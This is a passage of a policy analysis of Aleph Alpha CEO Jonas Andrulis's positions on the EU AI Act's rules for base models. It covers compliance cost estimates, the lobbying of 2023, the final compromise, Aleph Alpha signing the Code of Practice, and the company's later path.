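If fixed costs are the problem, moving the duties from models to applications does not solve it. DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023), a letter from European digital industry associations in the last weeks of the negotiations, warned that a company with 50 employees could face costs of well over 300,000 euros to bring a single AI-enabled product to market. It attributed the figure to European Commission data. The Future Society took its figure of about 330,000 euros for a quality management system from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, so the two figures probably have the same origin.

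The Commission's 2021 proposal put hardly any duties on developers of base models, so that figure is a cost of complying with the rules for high-risk uses. DigitalEurope nevertheless used it in a letter asking the EU to concentrate on high-risk uses and limit the rules for base models to transparency. Many more small companies build applications than train base models. A law that puts no duties on developers spares a few firms like Aleph Alpha, but the start-ups that build on their models still have to pay for compliance.

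Some of those start-ups would gain from duties on developers. In the 15 interviews behind the Bertelsmann Stiftung white paper of October 2025, small firms said they had no effective legal way to get the information they needed from base-model developers. Article 25 requires the original provider of an AI system to help a company that turns it into a high-risk system, but the developer of a base model has no such duty. The problem was worst with open-source models, where one legal technology firm said it had "no real insight" into the training.

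The same interviews support Andrulis on how the Act affects small companies in general. Interviewees said that small firms struggled more than corporations that had legal departments, and that customers were turning to large providers because they assumed those providers' products were more likely to comply. The head of a health technology company said that a start-up making a high-risk device had to hire a regulatory officer on its first day, along with its chief technology officer. Most of these comments concern the rules for uses of AI. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it to cover a range of views, so it cannot show how common these experiences are.

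For base models, the final Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations spares small developers the most expensive duties. Companies that can afford to train models on this scale can also afford the testing those duties require. The Future Society counted six companies with models above 10²⁴ operations in 2023, and Aleph Alpha was not among them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found fewer than ten developers worldwide with models above 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

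Aleph Alpha should have welcomed such a threshold on grounds of cost, but the joint statement of autumn 2023 opposed it. The company may have hoped to grow past the threshold with the money it was raising. It may also have cared more about limiting the law to uses of AI than about who bore the costs.

### Costs since the Act was adopted

Measured costs are still hard to find. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates of up to 400,000 euros for making a system or model comply with the Act, or 17 percent on top of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) also gives the 17 percent figure, citing a 2021 study. That study appeared two years before Parliament wrote Article 28b, so it could not have measured what a base-model developer pays under the Act.

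Aleph Alpha's conduct suggests that the lighter duties in the final Act were manageable. Sohn (2024), who dealt with legal matters at the company, explained in a June 2024 presentation how a developer could give its customers the information the Act requires through a model card (a short description of a model and its limits), the service documentation and the contract. A company that sells to banks and ministries has to write most of this anyway. In July 2025, days before the duties took effect, Aleph Alpha signed the EU's voluntary code for base models, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). Its accounts for that year do not list compliance costs separately, but they show a loss of 34 million euros, far more than any of these estimates could explain.

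### Why Aleph Alpha left the race

In September 2024, Andrulis told Bergen that Aleph Alpha no longer competed to build the best large models because a European language model alone was "not sufficient as a business model" and did not justify the investment. He said the field had consolidated around a few rich companies, which had set off an expensive contest for computing power. He did not blame the AI Act. A month later, he told a conference that spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips made no economic sense, according to Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. He said the tech giants could afford it because they used language models to strengthen their existing businesses and did not need a return on the models themselves.

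Cost estimates support his view. The Future Society estimated that the chips for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would cost 135 million euros, nearly as much as all the equity Aleph Alpha had raised since its foundation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold every year since 2020, and that a training programme in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If a programme costs 300 million dollars, spending one million on compliance adds a third of one percent.

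Andrulis also had reason to prefer an explanation that put the cause outside his company. People close to Aleph Alpha told Bergen about slow decisions and the pressure of being a national champion. Some said it had turned down a financing offer from Intel and concentrated on German customers, although others in the company wanted to expand abroad. Andrulis would not comment on the Intel offer, but said he had preferred investors who did not require the company to buy their computing resources.

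None of these accounts gives regulation as a cause, but this is weaker evidence against his argument than it looks. Article 28b never became law, and the duties that replaced it did not apply until August 2025, so in 2024 they could have hurt the company only by making customers and investors cautious. By then Andrulis was also selling software to organisations that worried about compliance, so he would hardly have wanted to complain about the rules. The investor Ludwig Ensthaler told Bergen that German companies had to meet particular privacy and regulatory requirements and that Aleph Alpha was "best positioned" to serve them.

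Aleph Alpha itself later joined the consolidation Andrulis described by agreeing to merge with Cohere. The merger, which still needed regulators' approval when the companies signed the agreement, is meant to create a rival to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Potter (2026) in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*.

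## What Andrulis said before and after the Act was adopted

Readers can compare Andrulis's warnings about Article 28b with what he said after a milder law replaced it, but they cannot check them against what the article would have done to Aleph Alpha, because it never took effect. He ran the company throughout the negotiations and for more than a year after the EU adopted the Act, though several statements from those years came from the company and do not mention him.

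### The letter of June 2023

At the end of June 2023, about two weeks after Parliament adopted its draft, more than 150 executives and other signatories asked the EU to revise it. In the *Offener Brief an die Vertreter der Europäischen Kommission* (2023), they objected that the draft would regulate base models heavily regardless of their use. They predicted that compliance costs and liability risks would be disproportionate, innovative companies would move abroad, and investors would withdraw from European base models.

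Andrulis had told the Bundestag much the same in May, but neither he nor anyone else from Aleph Alpha signed. Mistral's three founders did, as did the chief executive and the chairman of the German AI Association. His reason is unknown, but he had grounds to dislike the remedy. In May he had complained that the draft left too much to authorities and standards bodies, and the signatories wanted the law to state only general principles and leave a body of experts to work out the rules and keep adapting them.

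Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, signed this appeal for Europe's technological sovereignty, which fits badly with Andrulis's suspicion that rich US companies wanted strict rules. Philipp Hacker also signed, although he had told the Bundestag in May that some minimum standards should apply to models, so signing did not imply opposition to all rules for models.

Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's negotiators, replied that "the aggressive lobby of a few is hijacking other serious companies". According to Krempl and Hahn's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, he described the draft as a light regime that required transparency and "Nothing else". This was inaccurate, because Article 28b also required developers to find and reduce foreseeable risks, the duty Andrulis had attacked first.

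### November 2023

By the autumn Parliament itself was moving away from Article 28b. After talks on 24 October, agreement seemed close on a system of tiers, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models. According to a chronology of the negotiations by the law firm Taylor Wessing, these duties would mainly have affected leading developers from outside Europe. Spain, which held the Council presidency, presented a draft on 5 November that would still have required every developer to document what its model could and could not do and to show that it complied with copyright law.

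Four days later, Germany, France and Italy turned against the plan at a meeting of a Council working group. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises. They argued that the risks came from how people apply AI and not from "the technology itself", and wanted the law to focus on AI systems and their uses. Developers of base models would follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, and would face penalties only after repeated breaches.

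This was Andrulis's argument about use, now made by three governments. They asked for more on bias than he had, and more than the final Act requires of ordinary developers. But a developer that ignored the code would have faced no penalty the first time.

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, rejected the paper within days. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, quotes his post: "We cannot accept [their] proposal on foundation models". Voss argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, and that Parliament was asking for exactly this. If he was right, the two sides disagreed less about what developers should do than about whether the rules should be binding.

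Andrulis made his most dramatic statement about the Act the same month, at an AI conference held by *Handelsblatt*: "It could turn out in a way that is existential for us." The quote comes from Eulerpool's *Critical Two Weeks*, an English text on a finance website that appears to be a machine summary of a *Handelsblatt* report. The German original has not been found, so his exact wording is uncertain, and the summary does not link the warning to any particular provision.

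The warning would have been easier to defend in May, when every developer faced the whole of Article 28b. By November the costly duties were meant for the most powerful models, and Aleph Alpha had just announced its half-billion-dollar financing. In his favour, nobody had settled which models counted as most powerful. The Council wanted to give the Commission 18 months after the Act's entry into force to decide, so a company that hoped to train larger models could not know which duties it would face. That uncertainty was a real problem for the company, but not an existential threat.

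According to Eulerpool, developers like Aleph Alpha also claim that security filters can only work in the application. This argument was weak, because developers can also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. In 2024 Aleph Alpha published a version of its own model called "control-aligned", and aligning a model usually means training it further so that it behaves as people want.

### Aleph Alpha's influence on Berlin

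Several writers concluded that the German government had acted for Aleph Alpha. Taylor Wessing wrote that the three governments had changed course under pressure from their national AI companies, and Jascha Bareis made the same claim on Verfassungsblog. Meyer wrote more cautiously that the governments' motives were "likely a lot closer to home" than any sympathy for US firms, and mentioned Berlin's enthusiasm for Aleph Alpha. None of these writers cites a document or an official to show that the company caused the change.

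The company's access to the government is much better documented. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, including some with Scholz, Habeck and the digital minister, Volker Wissing. In August the government invited Andrulis to its retreat at Meseberg, where he met the whole cabinet. The German group LobbyControl obtained lobbying papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate the application of models, not the models themselves.

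Aleph Alpha took a harder line in those papers than in that autumn's joint statement, where it offered a list of duties for every base model. The papers also contain the clearest known statement of the view people associate with Andrulis, but the company wrote them, and Corporate Europe Observatory paraphrases them without quoting a sentence.

The government adopted the position in the papers, but it could have found it elsewhere. The Commission's 2021 proposal and the member states' 2022 text had both based the rules on how AI is used. In November 2023 the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose two-tier rules, as Table.Media's *Industrie fordert neuen Ansatz für Foundation Models* (2023) reported the day before the three governments circulated their paper. SAP, Siemens and a business forum close to Scholz's Social Democrats sent their own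 letter to the chancellery and two ministries. SAP had an interest in the outcome because it had invested in Aleph Alpha and wanted a choice of base models for its own products.

The politicians also had their own reasons. In an internal memo from April 2023, which Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, the economy ministry recommended making itself "visible" in AI because of the broad media coverage.

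The evidence for influence is stronger in France. Stanislas Polu, who founded the AI company Dust, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had said something one week and seen Macron make an announcement based on it the next. Nobody at Aleph Alpha seems to have claimed anything similar. Andrulis probably helped keep the German government opposed to the tiers when it might have accepted them. Corporate Europe Observatory claims that he and Mistral "tipped the scales", but its evidence does not establish that.

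### "Not horrible"

The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December 2023. Four days later Aleph Alpha said in a press release that it "moderately welcomes" the compromise. The release does not quote Andrulis. The company expected the late changes to prevent overregulation in certain areas, but warned that the many undefined legal terms would leave smaller providers like itself in legal uncertainty. It also thought developers would need more staff and technical effort to follow rules designed to keep up with the technology. It promised to implement the Act "in an exemplary manner".

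In his evidence in May, Andrulis had already complained about vague terms. The claim that the company had "always advocated a moderate regulatory approach" is more doubtful, because its lobbying papers had asked for models not to be regulated at all.

In a television interview on 24 January 2024, Andrulis said that policymakers should support smaller companies against the dominance of big technology firms. "We need a somewhat fair environment," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024). The report also paraphrases his criticism that the Act risked diverting founders' energy from innovation to compliance.

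At that point Germany's approval of the final text was in doubt. In a statement of 26 January, the German AI Association criticised parts of the text, especially the definition of AI, but asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage (KI Bundesverband, 2024). With European elections approaching, it feared months of uncertainty for conventional companies that wanted to introduce AI products.

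Andrulis said something similar four days later. *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says* (Clark, 2024) quotes him as calling earlier drafts "much worse" and warning that compliance costs would "weigh heavily" on the industry. The article appeared three days before a key meeting on the Act, so he may have wanted to signal that the German government didn't need to block it for his company's sake.

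By March, Andrulis sounded more content. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him as saying, "The current version of the AI Act is fine," and crediting "a lot of work" for improvements at the end, but it does not give the date or occasion of the remark. The group treats the outcome as a victory for the three governments, whereas Hacker told a press briefing in January that their opposition had very probably failed, according to Science Media Center (2024).

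The two judgments start from different proposals:

| | Parliament's draft, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rules for developers | Binding law | Code of conduct | Binding law, with a voluntary code for showing compliance |
| Looking for risks and reducing them | Every developer | No general duty, but data sheets with the results of bias studies | Only developers of models with systemic risk |
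| Penalties | Yes | Only after repeated breaches | Yes, from August 2026 |

Hacker is right that the governments did not get their main demand, since the Act imposes binding duties on developers of base models. But smaller developers did much better under the final Act than they would have under Parliament's draft, so Andrulis had good reason to prefer it without having changed his mind.

### Compliance as a selling point

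Aleph Alpha launched PhariaAI in late summer 2024, weeks after the Act entered into force, and made compliance part of its sales pitch. Andrulis wrote on the company's blog that the software was a turning point for organisations that wanted to use AI "without jeopardizing their compliance or losing their own sovereignty", according to Heise's *PhariaAI*. The article also reports the company's broader claim that anyone who uses PhariaAI complies with the AI Act.

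That cannot be true in general. If the risk depends on how a system is used, as Andrulis argued in 2023, then so does compliance. A company that uses PhariaAI to screen job candidates takes on duties, such as human supervision of the system, that no supplier can fulfil for it. PhariaAI's tools for tracing and auditing results can help with this work, and Aleph Alpha could reasonably have promised that much.

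Aleph Alpha also offered its own model, Pharia-1, with PhariaAI, and said it had trained the model in accordance with EU and national law, including copyright and data protection law. It published the weights and training code but made them freely available only for educational purposes. That restriction would probably disqualify the model from the Act's open-source exemptions, so Aleph Alpha would have to meet all of a developer's ordinary duties for it.

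By then the company had turned from the text of the Act to its application in Germany. The Bundestag's *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2026) records that in June 2024 the company registered a new lobbying goal, a workable German implementing law with little bureaucracy, clearly designated supervisory authorities and the same rules in every member state.

### The Code of Practice

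The duties for developers of base models have applied since 2 August 2025 (Latham & Watkins, 2025). Five days earlier, Aleph Alpha had notified the Commission's AI Office that it intended to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. It chose the chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed the code.

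Bertuzzi connects the choice of chapters with Aleph Alpha's move from frontier models to software for businesses. The missing chapter would have had little to do with its models anyway. Both versions of Pharia-1 have "7B" in their names, for seven billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model that size on ten trillion tokens would take 4.2 × 10²³ operations, about 4 percent of the threshold for systemic risk.

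Aleph Alpha explained its decision in *A Signature and a Stance*, a blog post that does not name Andrulis. The company praised the code for transparency towards companies that build on a model, for obligations that grow with the provider's size, and for enforcement through dialogue. It also expected more legal certainty, and said it had contributed to the drafting at the AI Office's invitation.

These reasons closely match Andrulis's 2023 complaints about unequal burdens, vague terms and secretive suppliers, so the company could support the code without giving up what he had said about costs. The post's claim that progress comes from engaging with rules, not from "resisting" them, is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lobbying papers.

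Aleph Alpha's interests had also changed. It now adapted other developers' models for its customers, so it stood to benefit from the requirement that those developers explain their models.

Andrulis was still chief executive at the time, so he was responsible for the signature. But the reasons for signing came from the company, and he is not known to have commented on the code himself.

### After Andrulis left

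In August 2025 Reto Spörri joined Andrulis as co-chief executive. That October, Aleph Alpha announced that Andrulis would become "Chairman of the Board" and continue to support the team. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* describes the offer as a seat on the advisory board. It also reports that early in 2026 he told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, "I'm out." The newspaper wrote that the company had pushed him out, but he declined to comment on the new management.

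Statements by Aleph Alpha from 2026 therefore don't show what Andrulis thinks. In its July 2026 Lobbyregister entry, which lists Spörri and Ilhan Scheer as heads of the company, Aleph Alpha asks for the Act to be applied in a practical way and for the interests of providers based in Germany to be considered. It does not ask the EU to repeal the rules for base models.

Andrulis's public statements in 2026 are about his new company, CNTR. He told Tech.eu that most AI systems reduce people to "temporary gap-fillers", which he called a dead end, and that he wanted people and machines to make decisions together. In November 2026 he was due to discuss Germany's adoption of AI at a business conference in Berlin, according to Roland Berger, the consultancy that invested in CNTR. No comment he made on the AI Act in 2025 or 2026 has been found.

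The first months of 2024 matter most for judging whether Andrulis changed his view or only his tone. His tone certainly changed, from "existential" to "not horrible" and then "fine". But the law had changed too, and he kept complaining about its cost after the agreement. He is not on record as accepting in principle that the law should regulate base models, or as repeating after December 2023 that it should not. The simplest explanation is that he still held his view but no longer had much reason to fight for it, since his company could meet the remaining duties and even advertise that it did.

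### Models first, uses later

The Act's timetable has since moved in the opposite direction from the one he wanted. The EU originally planned to apply the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as screening job candidates, in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

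Developers of base models will therefore have had duties under the Act for 28 months before the high-risk duties apply to companies that use AI to screen job applicants. Some rules on how AI is used already apply, including the bans on certain practices. But the strict duties for dangerous uses, which were the core of the original proposal and fit Andrulis's argument best, do not apply yet.

The delay spares small companies some costs for now, so Andrulis might welcome it. It may also affect his own company, CNTR. Roland Berger's *Jonas Andrulis launches new AI startup* (2026) describes CNTR's goal as a new category of agent-based applications for industry. If any of its products serve a high-risk use, CNTR will have to meet the duties that the EU has postponed.
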